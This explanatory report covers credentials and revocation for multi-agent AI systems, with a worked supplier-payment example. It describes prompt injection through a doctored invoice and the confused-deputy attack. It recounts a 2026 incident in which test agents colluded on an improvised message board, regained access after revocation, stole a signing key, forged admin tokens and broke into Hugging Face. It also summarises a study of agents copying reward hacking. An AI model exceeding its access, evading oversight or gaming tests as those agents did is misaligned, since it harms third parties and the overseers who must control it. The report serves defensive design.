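# Authentication, Credential Lifetime and Revocation in Multi-Agent AI Systems

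## How agents get and use credentials

A multi-agent AI system is a set of programs, called agents, that divide a task among themselves. A language model controls each agent by choosing an action, which the agent carries out by calling a tool or another agent. The result goes back to the model, and the loop repeats until the task ends. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a primary agent splits the task and assigns the pieces to other agents. Passing on authority in this way is called delegation, and a series of delegations is a delegation chain, which should start with a human's grant of authority. The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the agents act.

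The tools at the end of the chain are ordinary business systems such as databases, mail servers and payment services. They receive a request and a credential, but have no view of the human who started the work. A credential is data that an agent presents to show who it is or what it may do. If someone hijacks an agent or steals its credential, or if the agent is seen misbehaving, the organisation has to make those systems stop accepting the credential. Withdrawing a credential or a delegation before it expires is called revocation. How much a compromised agent can still do after the organisation decides to stop it, and for how long, depends largely on how it got its credentials and who checks them.

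The number of agent tools for which credentials matter has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides whether that party may do what it asks. A payment service can verify which agent is calling and still have no reason to let it pay a given invoice. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, and delegation, which limits how much authority each agent receives. On either account, the model's choice to call a tool is only a proposal that another component has to authorize.

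Suppose a company's finance team uses a planner agent to handle supplier invoices. The planner delegates to three other agents. A search agent finds invoices and purchase orders in the company's files, a payments agent can instruct a payment service, and a contracts agent, run by another firm, checks the supplier's terms. Each of the four agents can make 10 calls a second, so one that goes wrong for a minute can make 600 calls.

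### Keys, certificates and tokens

Most modern credentials rely on public-key signatures. A program generates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it can give to anyone. It signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A valid signature proves that a holder of the private key signed exactly this message, but not who that holder is.

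A certificate is a short document that contains a public key, a name and an expiry time, and is signed by a certificate authority. The authority is one example of an issuer, a service that creates credentials and can refuse to renew them. The system that checks the certificate is called a verifier. If it already has the authority's public key, it can check the certificate without contacting anybody. Because certificates aren't secret, the verifier also has the presenter sign fresh data to show that it holds the matching private key. This second check is called proof of possession. When both ends of a connection perform it, the arrangement is called mutual TLS, after the protocol that secures web traffic.

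A bearer token requires no proof of possession, so it works for whoever holds it. The most basic kind is the API key, a fixed string that an online service gives to a developer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Back to the Future* that people often leave such keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it.

The issuer of a signed token writes and signs a few fields, called claims, that specify whom the token concerns, what it permits and when it expires. The usual format is the JSON Web Token. A verifier with the issuer's public key can then trust the claims and reject the token after the expiry time. The period from issue to expiry is the token's lifetime. But the signature protects only the contents. Unless the token also names a public key and the verifier requires proof that the presenter holds the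 matching private key (proof of possession), it is still a bearer token, and a thief can present it as easily as the agent can.

An agent also needs a first credential to request others. Many deployments use workload identity, which an issuer gives to a running program after checking where and how it runs. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) name SPIFFE, an open framework for such identities, as one candidate for agents. Surapani and colleagues advise keeping this identity separate from the authority to act, so that the credential an agent receives at start-up does not by itself give access to everything.

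### OAuth 2.0

OAuth 2.0 is the usual way to give a program limited access to a service without giving it anyone's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines four roles. The resource owner can grant access; in the example, this is the finance manager, who can approve payments from the company's account. The client, here the planner, makes requests on the owner's behalf. The authorization server is the issuer of access tokens, and the resource server, here the payment service, is the verifier, which accepts requests that carry those tokens. The client obtains the owner's approval, exchanges it for an access token at the authorization server, and presents the token to the resource server, which checks it and serves the request. Each token grants a set of permissions, called its scope, for a set duration. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which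 the client can use only with that server, to get a new access token when the old one expires. OAuth was not designed to deal efficiently with agents that delegate to further agents, as *Overlaying Governance* (2026) observes.

Agent builders have nonetheless adopted it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which agents find and call tools. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) treats the tool server as an OAuth resource server and the agent's side as an OAuth client. Authorization is optional in MCP, and tool servers that run as local processes take their credentials from the environment instead.

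### One payment, step by step

Suppose the manager wants to pay a supplier's invoice of €4,200, and the payment service is an MCP server that accepts tokens from the company's authorization server. The payment can follow the pattern in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft that combines existing standards for use with agents. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, has since adopted it as the basis for its own draft.

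1. The company's workload identity service checks where the planner and the payments agent are running and issues each a certificate that lasts an hour. Any system that either agent connects to can verify the certificate, along with proof that the agent holds the private key.
2. The manager tells the planner to pay. The planner sends the manager's browser to the authorization server, where the manager signs in with a passkey (a private key that the manager's own device guards) and approves the request. The authorization server verifies the passkey's signature.
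3. The authorization server returns an authorization code, a temporary string, to the planner through the browser. The planner redeems the code over a direct connection, using its certificate to identify itself. It also reveals a random secret whose hash, a short fingerprint, it sent with the original request, so that a thief who intercepts the code cannot redeem it. The authorization server verifies the code, the certificate and the secret, then issues an access token for use at the payments agent.
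4. The planner connects to the payments agent, and each verifies the other's certificate. The planner presents its access token, which the payments agent verifies.
5. The payments agent sends that token to the authorization server and identifies itself with its own certificate. The authorization server verifies both and issues a second access token, for use at the payment service. This is token exchange, an extension of OAuth.
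6. The payments agent sends the payment request with the second token attached. The payment service verifies the token, applies its own rules on amounts and payees, and pays the supplier.

Forwarding the planner's token in step 6 would save a round trip, but Kasselman and colleagues call that practice an anti-pattern, because each system that handles a token can leak or replay it. MCP servers must reject any token that the issuer did not make for them. The exchange also gives the authorization server an opportunity for attenuation, the narrowing of authority at each delegation so that it can never grow. If the second token has a lifetime of five minutes and the authorization server issues it at 10:00:00, its contents and the matching checks look like this:

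| Claim | Value in the second token | What the payment service checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's authorization server | It accepts this issuer, and the signature fits the issuer's public key |
| Subject | The finance manager | The manager may approve payments from this account |
| Client | The payments agent | This agent may call the service |
| Audience | The payment service | The value matches its own address |
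| Scope | Create payments | The scope covers the requested action |
| Expiry | 10:05:00 | Its own clock shows an earlier time |

If a token has expired or was issued for the wrong audience, the server returns a 401 error and the agent has to obtain a new token.

The table does not include the invoice number or the €4,200. "Create payments" is a typical OAuth scope, and it covers a payment to any payee that the service's own rules allow. This makes the payments agent's reach, meaning the set of actions it could carry out if compromised, much larger than the one payment the manager had in mind. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token carry details of one transaction. Google's Agent Payments Protocol goes further. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how it expresses the user's approval as a signed mandate that a hash ties to the contents of the transaction.

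The language model should not have access to any of these credentials. Kasselman and colleagues forbid this because text that manipulates the model could get it to disclose them. Instead, the program around the model attaches the token. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a stricter design, MiniScope, in which an intermediary makes the requests and the agent never holds a reusable credential. Both designs make credentials harder to steal, but they don't prevent a bad payment, because the program or the intermediary will attach a valid credential to any call within scope that the model picks.

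The planner connects to the contracts agent differently, through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for communication between agents from different vendors. The other firm publishes an Agent Card, a document that gives the agent's identity, address and authentication requirements. The planner reads the card and presents the required credential. The company can stop its own planner from calling the contracts agent, but it cannot directly revoke credentials that the other firm issued to that agent.

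### A token is a stored decision

The check in step 6 mostly repeats an earlier decision. At 10:00:00 the authorization server checked the planner's token, the payments agent's certificate and the company's policy, granted the request, and recorded that decision in a signed token. If the manager discovers a problem at 10:01:00 and withdraws the approval, the authorization server updates its records, but the token in the payments agent's memory doesn't change. Its signature is still valid, and it has four minutes left before it expires. The payment service has only the token, the issuer's public key and its own clock to go on, so it would still approve the payment.

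The exposure window is the time between the decision to revoke a credential and the last action a verifier accepts with it. Here it can last 240 seconds. At 10 calls a second, that allows 2,400 payment requests unless the payment service limits the rate or the total.

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) advises tool servers to validate the token on every call and not to cache the decision. This catches a token that expires during a session. But a signed token's contents are fixed when it is issued, so validating it more often does not by itself show whether it has since been revoked.

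Hardt's OAuth specification leaves the format of access tokens open, so a token can be a meaningless reference that the verifier must look up. In a procedure called introspection, the verifier sends the token to the authorization server, which replies whether it is still active. The manager's withdrawal would then take effect at the next lookup. But a payments agent at full speed causes 10 lookups a second, and when the authorization server is down, the payment service must either refuse every payment or accept some unchecked. If its operators save each reply for 30 seconds to reduce the load, they create a stored copy again, with an exposure window of up to 30 seconds.

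The second access token is one of several records of earlier checks and decisions. The certificate from step 1 records what the workload identity service found when it last checked the agent. The planner's access token is a separate record, and revoking it has no effect on the signed token that the authorization server has already derived from it. Any refresh token would let its holder fetch new access tokens until the authorization server refuses. The manager's approval is also a stored decision. Dissanayaka points out that OAuth captures consent once, at the grant, while the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later. Requesting approval before every payment would keep consent fresh, but NIST warns that frequent prompts train people to click "allow" without reading.

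### How agents differ from ordinary software

Stored decisions are as old as OAuth, and they are fairly manageable in ordinary software. Hardt's example is a printing service that holds a token for someone's photos. If the owner changes her mind, the service may fetch a few more photos before the token expires, because that is what its code does. An agent with leftover authority is much harder to predict. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, contrasts the fixed, auditable function of a traditional program with an agent's behaviour, which depends on the data it encounters, so the same identity may attempt very different actions from one run to the next. A reasonable estimate of the damage can therefore start from the code for the printing service, but has to start from everything the token permits for the payments agent.

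Agents can do more damage than people in the same four minutes because they work faster. A clerk with a revoked login might make a handful of payments in that time, compared with the agent's 2,400 requests. Agents also try other ways to get access when one is blocked. NIST notes that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may exploit vulnerabilities or use forgotten credentials to gain more access. Agents also work unattended. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes agents that evaluate intermediate results and continue across several systems long after the user's first interaction. Refresh tokens therefore matter more for them than for a web application that someone is actively using.

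Agents can also create other agents. If the planner starts five search agents, each may hold its own token, and a revocation that names only the planner leaves those tokens valid. Kalyanasundaram therefore wants retiring an agent to also remove the identities and delegations derived from it.

Finally, agents take instructions from text they read. Surapani and colleagues point to the email inbox, which an agent has permission to read and where an outsider can plant commands. The supplier's invoice carries the same risk. An accounting program extracts the amount and ignores the rest of the page. But if the small print contains an instruction to pay a different account, the search agent's model may treat it like any other instruction, and the planner may pass it on to a payments agent whose token is valid.

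## What it means for an agent to be compromised

An agent is compromised when someone other than its principal controls how its authority is used, or when the agent uses that authority to pursue a goal other than its principal's. This definition covers attacks with and without a stolen credential, because a company has to stop both. An outsider can plant an instruction in an invoice that makes the payments agent send money using its own valid token. A thief who copies that token from a log file can send the same money without the agent's involvement. An honest mistake, such as reading €4,200 as €42,000, is not a compromise, though many of the same limits would contain the damage.

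What the adversary holds determines what the company has to withdraw:

| Case | What the adversary holds | What it can do in the payments example | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text steers the agent (prompt injection) | Influence over the model's output, but no credential | Have the payments agent pay any payee that its token and the service's own rules allow | A narrow token; checks on payee and amount outside the model |
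| Stolen token | A copy of a bearer token | Call the payment service from any machine until the token expires, at most five minutes after issue | Proof of possession; a short lifetime |
| Stolen private key | The payments agent's key and certificate | Pose as the payments agent for up to an hour, and exchange any planner token it intercepts for a payment token | Hardware that never releases the key; a short-lived certificate |
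| Wrong goal | No outsider; the agent has its own valid credentials | Make any payment in scope, and look for more credentials | A narrow token; monitoring; an issuer that refuses to renew |
| Compromised parent | The planner's credentials and its position above the other agents | Give false orders to all three agents and start new ones | Attenuation; withdrawal of everything the planner delegated |
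| Compromised issuer | The authorization server's signing key | Create a token for any user, with any scope and expiry | A new signing key at every verifier |

If planted text or a wrong goal is steering the payments agent, shutting the agent down ends the payments. Shutting it down does not stop a thief who already has the agent's token, and the thief is not limited to the agent's 10 calls a second.

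A stolen private key is more serious, because proof of possession, the usual defence against token theft, only works while the key stays secret. *Delegation Without Trust* reports a test in which a stolen token worked once the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. The paper treats this as an assumption of its design rather than a flaw. In the payments example, the thief cannot make a payment with the key alone. They also need a token from the planner, which they can get only by diverting the planner's connection or finding a leaked token.

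An attacker who compromises the issuer can make new tokens faster than anyone can revoke them. In every other case, the company can tell the authorization server to stop issuing tokens to the compromised party, but here the attacker makes the tokens. The only remedy is for every verifier to stop trusting the old signing key, which also invalidates every legitimate token signed with it.

### The confused deputy

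An agent steered by planted text is what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program with real authority that someone tricks into using that authority on their behalf.

Suppose the doctored invoice gives a new bank account, and at 10:00:30 the payments agent asks the payment service to send €4,200 there. The token passes every check the payment service makes, from issuer to expiry. If the service also requires proof of possession, the payments agent can provide it, since it rightfully holds the key.

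A valid signature doesn't show why the key holder sent a message, and in this case the rightful holder did send it. The audit log also looks normal, tracing the payment back through two agents to the manager's passkey.

*Delegation Without Trust* separates the confused deputy from privilege escalation, in which injected text leads an agent to seek permissions that its task doesn't require. If the payments agent asked for permission to edit supplier records, the authorization server could refuse because the request is outside the grant. A confused deputy stays inside the grant, so checking its requests against the grant won't catch it unless the grant is narrower. A token that named the payee and the amount would stop the false payment, but only if those details came from somewhere the attacker could not write. The company's register of suppliers is a safer source for the account number than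 the doctored invoice. If the planner takes the number from the invoice and the manager approves it without noticing, the token will authorize the theft.

### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider was steering them. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model trained for persistence and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

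METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent staff to OpenAI to study the agents' transcripts. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found one another on a message board that the agents had improvised inside an internal service for installing software. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

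*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face reports about 17,600 recovered actions and infers that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. On either account, the agents wanted a passing score, so this is a case of a wrong goal.

The incident quickly became a case of stolen credentials as well. People sometimes publish access tokens by accident, and the agents searched for them. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

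| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| May 13 | One agent used a Hugging Face user's token that was already public | |
| May 26 | Agents used six exposed Hugging Face tokens | Around this time an OpenAI team noticed the message board and disallowed internet access |
| June 26–27 | Agents turned a shared credential into administrator access to the software service | OpenAI traced an alert to the evaluation and let it continue |
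| July 5 | | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 8 | Agents regained internet access and rebuilt the message board with requests that needed no credential | |
| July 10 | An agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face tokens with write access and shared them | |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | |
| July 13 | Agents stole the software service's signing key | |
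| Week of July 13 | | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and disclosed the attack on July 16 |
| July 19 | Agents running on a different internal model used the stolen key material to forge a new administrator token | An alert fired and OpenAI began stopping the evaluation |
| July 20 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |
| July 25 | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model |

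OpenAI has no evidence that the use of tokens on May 26 led to the July attack, but the behaviour existed about six weeks before anyone acted on it. The companies found the connection when OpenAI's responders came across Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two.

Better credentials would have helped at several points. The 14 tokens worked for whoever held them. If Hugging Face had required proof of possession, an agent that found only a token could not have used it, and a token that lasted an hour would probably have expired before anyone came across it in a public dataset. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly concludes that the agents relied mostly on exposed service credentials once they could run code, and it recommends least privilege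 and short-lived credentials. A separate weakness at OpenAI was that many workloads shared one credential, so nobody could revoke one agent's access without cutting off the others. OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads in early July.

Narrow authority also limited an agent's access in at least one case. A GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials from one of Hugging Face's machines, and the system let it read information about that machine but refused its requests for broader access.

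Credential controls could not have prevented the central part of the break-in, though. The exposed tokens gave the agents ordinary user accounts, and an attacker with its own account could presumably have got as far. The agents entered the production systems through previously unknown flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded data. An agent running code on a machine can use the machine's credentials from there, so its requests pass a check on where they come from. Short credential lifetimes are not much help either, because the machine keeps receiving new credentials. The agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

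The July 5 revocation removed the credential that the agents were using, but they returned within three days by a route that didn't require one. The stolen signing key then made OpenAI's software service a compromised issuer. The agents could make administrator tokens whenever they liked, so they didn't need to keep a foothold in the system. Six days later, agents from a different model were able to pick up the leftover key material.

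Late detection also caused much of the damage. OpenAI's alert on July 19 came eight days after the break-in began. By then Hugging Face had revoked the affected credentials, but OpenAI, which was running the agents, had not begun to stop them. Short token lifetimes help little while agents keep running and can look for new credentials. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which checks models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

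### Compromise that travels in genuine messages

Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, while others hesitated and then went along. OpenAI describes one agent that recognised it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and continued. Signed messages would have shown which agent wrote "GO", but that agent had no authority to permit anything.

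*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how much agents copy one another's rule-breaking when the channel between them is legitimate, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty visible test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code only to satisfy a test and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time.

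Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's submissions, which an automatic check labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The experiments did not use signatures, but signatures would have made no difference in the live teams, because the entries came from real teammates through the system's own channel and every signature would have been valid.

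Catching cheats only partly stopped other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record also cheated. The record still contained working code that passed the faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the share at 12%.

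An agent's memory mattered more than its credentials. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. If a company revokes the original cheater's token but leaves its work in the shared record, it therefore removes one source of cheating but not what the other agents learned from it. Restarting the affected agents with a clean context looks more promising.

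Vaid's results are strong, but they cover only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. Most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since an earlier study found an older Claude model copying far more often than GPT-5.5. Cheating on a test is also very different from stealing money, but the mechanism would carry over easily to the invoice example. If the payments agent can read that a colleague split a large invoice in two to stay under an approval limit, and that both halves went through, it has a method and an apparent precedent, and every message it relied on is authentic.

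### Designing for a model that an attacker controls

*Delegation Without Trust* proposes a standard for these conditions, which it calls the untrusted-model property. Assume that an attacker writes everything the model outputs. The system meets the standard if the agent still cannot exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it, cannot use a stolen credential away from the program it belongs to, and leaves a trail that connects its actions to their source. The argument for designing this way has four premises:

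1. An agent's model acts on text that outsiders and other agents can write, and nobody can guarantee that it will ignore a planted instruction. It may also go wrong with no outsider involved, as OpenAI's agents did.
2. A verifier gives the same answer to a valid request whatever led the model to make it. The confused deputy is the proof of this.
3. If the model itself decides whether an action is permitted, anyone who controls its output also controls that decision.
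4. Nobody knows in advance which agent will go wrong, or when.

The limits on an agent therefore have to come from components that the model cannot influence, and they have to keep the possible damage tolerable even when an attacker controls the agent. Three of the four widely used agent frameworks surveyed in the same paper supplied no such limits by default.

The premise about planted instructions is the most open to dispute, because models are getting better at resisting them. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted Vaid's accepted cheats in all 84 attempts, and OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. These are large improvements, but 84 successes out of 84 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.5%. Even a rate of one in 1,000 gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000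 independent attempts, and agents that influence one another do not fail independently. An attacker can also keep rewording the invoice. Better models make hijacks rarer, but the damage a hijack can do depends on limits outside the model.

The standard limits misuse but does not prevent it, so a false payment within the token's scope still satisfies it. *Delegation Without Trust* also assumes that the issuer and the verifiers work correctly. OpenAI's agents attacked those components and took control of one. A design that meets the standard can still fail if the agent can break the software that enforces it.

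A more practical objection is that the standard makes agents less useful. People use an agent because they cannot list every step in advance. A manager who asks it to pay everything due this week may not know who the payees are, so a token for one named payment would not help. *Delegation Without Trust* reports that each check in its prototype took about 2.6 microseconds, which answers the worry about speed but not the more serious worry about flexibility. OpenAI's experience shows how restrictions can hold up work. It had given its test agents access to a software-installation service because some of their work needed it. After the incident, it initially denied all outbound network access to the affected type of workload, and at the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

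A partial answer is that the standard limits the consequences of an agent's actions but leaves most of its choices free. The model can still read invoices, compare them with purchase orders, decide which are due and draft the payments. Fixed limits are needed only on actions that could cause large losses if an attacker controlled the agent. The company might let the payments agent pay anyone on its supplier register without approval, up to €5,000 a payment and €50,000 a week. The manager can raise these limits, knowing that the weekly limit is the most a hijacked agent could lose in a week. Paying a new supplier would need a person's approval, so some tasks would stall until someone was available.

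This works for payments because the dangerous action is easy to name. Naming it is much harder for agents that write and run code, so the objection still mostly applies to them. OpenAI's agents started with little more than permission to install software packages, and nobody designing that permission had reason to think of it as access to another company's servers.

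## How agents prove who they are to one another

When the planner connects to the payments agent, each checks a certificate that names the other. That name could refer to the company that operates the agent, the model that chooses its actions, its configuration (the model together with its instructions and tools), one running copy of the program, or its current task. The choice affects revocation, because an organisation can withdraw access only from things its verifiers can tell apart. If every certificate names only the company, the organisation can't cut off one agent without cutting off all of the company's agents.

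### What an identity identifies

Suppose the company runs two copies of the payments agent with the same private key. Suppose also that the vendor replaces the agent's model overnight, and that the planner starts a search agent that lives for three seconds. Each way of naming agents handles these cases differently:

| The identity names | Two copies share a key | The model changes overnight | The agent lives three seconds |
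|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Both look like every other agent the company runs | Nothing changes | No new credential is needed, but logs don't show which agent acted |
| The model | Both look like every other customer's agents on that model | The name changes, and so must every access rule that uses it | It has the same name as any agent on that model |
| The configuration | Both have the same name | The name changes, so the company can review the agent before restoring access | The company can approve the configuration in advance |
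| The running copy | They should have different names, but the key can't tell them apart | Often nothing changes | The issuer has a fraction of a second to create a credential |
| The task | They have the same name if they work on the same task | Nothing changes | The credential can end with the task |

Under any of these schemes, if two copies of an agent share a key, the payment service cannot identify which copy sent a payment, and revoking the key stops both. The copies can share a name in access rules, but each needs its own key if the company wants to stop one without stopping the other.

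An overnight change to the model is harder to notice because the model often runs on the vendor's servers, while the program that calls it stays the same file on the company's machine. Checking that file doesn't reveal the change. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an industry group that works on digital identity, uses the term "identity drift" for agents whose capabilities change while their authorization stays the same. Kalyanasundaram proposes recording the model version when a company registers an agent. That helps only if someone updates the record, or if the issuer compares it with the model in use before renewing a credential.

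If an agent that runs for three seconds is issued a one-hour certificate, the certificate remains valid for 59 minutes and 57 seconds after the agent exits. This is harmless if the private key was deleted with the program, but dangerous if someone copied it. NIST observes that organisations commonly deploy short-lived agents without realising that their credentials need to be short-lived too.

Booth and colleagues left open whether identity data should be fixed or should change with the task. For revocation, the running copy of an agent seems the best thing to identify, since that is what a company would want to stop. The operator and configuration can be attributes of that copy, and the task fits better in the access token, which changes from job to job. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, which must stay stable for as long as the workload identity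 exists. Kalyanasundaram adds that every agent needs a named person or team accountable for it.

### How a program gets its first certificate

SPIFFE, the workload identity framework, has the issuer check the running program before giving a new agent its first credential. A developer could instead put a password in the agent's configuration file, but the password would have all the weaknesses of an API key. A SPIFFE identifier consists of a trust domain, which is the set of systems that rely on one certificate authority, and a path such as finance/payments-agent. SPIRE is software that implements SPIFFE.

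1. An administrator registers a rule with the SPIRE server, which is the issuer. The rule might give the payments agent's identifier to any program that runs from the approved software image under a particular user account.
2. Each machine runs a small helper program. (SPIRE calls it an agent, although it contains no language model.) The helper first shows the server which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
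3. The payments agent starts and requests an identity from the helper over a local connection. It presents no password. The helper uses the operating system to find out which process is at the other end, which account it runs under and which image it came from. This check is called attestation.
4. If the facts match the rule, the helper generates a key pair and the server signs a short-lived certificate for it. The helper passes the key and certificate to the payments agent.
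5. Before the certificate expires, the helper fetches a new key and certificate. The agent keeps running, and nobody has to remember the expiry date.

The evidence in step 3 can be stronger than an account name. Kasselman and colleagues list hardware-backed measurements and proof of where the software came from, and suggest that riskier deployments require several independent signals. The result of this assessment can affect whether the agent gets a credential, how long the credential lasts, and which identifier the agent receives. The company can repeat the assessment at each renewal and refuse to renew the credential.

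Attestation has a serious gap for agents that write and run code. If that code runs inside the payments agent's process, the helper detects the approved image and account and gives the code the certificate. Running generated code under a separate account with no registered rule would close this route, because the helper would find no rule that matches.

### Mutual TLS between two agents

Once both agents have certificates, the planner can open a connection to the payments agent. The two sides exchange fresh random values and derive a shared encryption key from them. The payments agent then sends its certificate and signs a hash of everything exchanged so far. The planner checks that the company's authority signed the certificate, that the certificate has not expired, that it names the payments agent, and that the signature on the hash matches the certificate's public key. The planner then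 sends its own certificate and signature, and the payments agent makes the same checks.

The signatures cover the fresh values, so a recording of an old connection can't be used to open a new one. The name check is easy to leave out, though. The search agent also has a valid certificate from the company's authority, so a payments agent that accepted any valid certificate would follow the search agent's instructions.

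TLS makes these checks when the connection opens. If the connection stays open for a day, the planner can keep sending orders even if the company refuses to renew the planner's one-hour certificate. The payments agent therefore has to close each connection when the certificate used to open it expires.

Mutual TLS also authenticates only the two ends of one connection. Many companies put a gateway or load balancer in front of their services, which ends the planner's connection and opens another. The payments agent then receives the gateway's certificate instead of the planner's. Kasselman and colleagues recommend signing the messages themselves, so that the proof passes through the gateway intact. One option is the Workload Proof Token, a short-lived signed note that names its intended recipient and contains a hash of the agent's identity token. Another is HTTP Message Signatures, with which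 the agent signs selected parts of each web request, including a hash of its contents. Neither ties a message to a particular connection, so a thief could capture a signed message and resend it unless the verifier rejects old and repeated messages.

### Why a copied token fails

The same idea protects access tokens. With a certificate-bound token, the payments agent uses mutual TLS to connect to the authorization server, which writes a hash of the agent's certificate into the token. The payment service compares that hash with the certificate on the incoming connection. If a thief presents the token over another connection, the certificate is wrong or missing and the service rejects the token. The token also stops working when the agent rotates its certificate, so the agent then needs a new one.

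Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, or DPoP, ties a token to an agent's key without relying on the connection. The payments agent generates a key pair and proves that it holds the private key when it requests a token, and the authorization server writes a hash of the public key into the token. For every call, the agent signs a new proof containing the request method (such as POST), the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The payment service checks each of these and confirms that the key that signed the proof matches the key hash in the token.

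Suppose a thief finds the payments agent's token in a log file while it is still valid:

| What the thief has | What the thief sends | What the payment service does |
|---|---|---|
| The token | The token alone | Refuses, because there is no proof |
| The token | The token and a proof signed with the thief's own key | Refuses, because that key does not match the token |
| The token and a proof the agent has already used | Both of them again | Refuses, if it remembers the unique numbers of recent proofs |
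| The token and an intercepted proof that never arrived | A different payment to the same address | May accept it while the proof is fresh |
| The token and the private key | A new proof | Accepts it until the token expires |

An attacker who intercepts a DPoP proof can use it to change a payment, because the proof does not cover the request body, which contains the payee and amount. HTTP Message Signatures can cover the body, so a payment service has good reason to require them as well. Still, intercepting a proof is much harder than finding an old token in a log, and NIST expects DPoP to mitigate many token thefts.

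Proof of possession also makes shutting down an agent more effective. If the token is tied to a key that exists only in the agent's memory, stopping the agent destroys the key and immediately makes every copy of the token useless. Storing the key in a security chip makes it even harder to steal, although code running on the machine may be able to use the chip to sign.

Binding a token to a key does not protect against a compromised issuer, because the attacker can bind a forged token to their own key. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) recounts a similar attack, in which foreign actors forged tokens with a stolen commercial signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. The new NIST and CISA guidance covers protecting signing keys, verifying tokens and revoking them. Adopting SPIFFE does not guarantee proof of possession,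 because one of its formats, the JWT-SVID, is a bearer credential.

### Agents from another organisation

The contracts agent belongs to another firm, whose certificate authority the planner's company does not trust. A2A's solution starts with the Agent Card. Kalyanasundaram reports that a recent revision of the protocol lets the publisher sign the card. The planner can then detect a forged or altered card, provided it already has a trustworthy way to get the other firm's public key.

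A signature makes the firm responsible for the card's claims but doesn't make them true. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security team Trustwave SpiderLabs in which a malicious agent advertises capabilities so attractive that other agents send it all their tasks. Authentication doesn't detect this attack because the agent never pretends to be anyone else. Kalyanasundaram thinks that federated signing of cards prevents this kind of spoofing, but that seems right only if the signer has tested the claims and is not the agent's owner.

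Decentralised identifiers let a verifier find the right public key without an account at a shared provider. An organisation or agent creates its own identifier, and anyone can look up the identifier's public keys in a published record, often on a blockchain. These identifiers are usually used with verifiable credentials, which are signed sets of claims that a holder can show to any verifier. The other firm might issue its contracts agent a credential stating who operates it, who is responsible for it and what it may do. Without contacting the firm, the planner looks up the firm's key, confirms that the firm is on a list of issuers it accepts, and checks the signature. The agent can choose to disclose only the claims relevant to the job.

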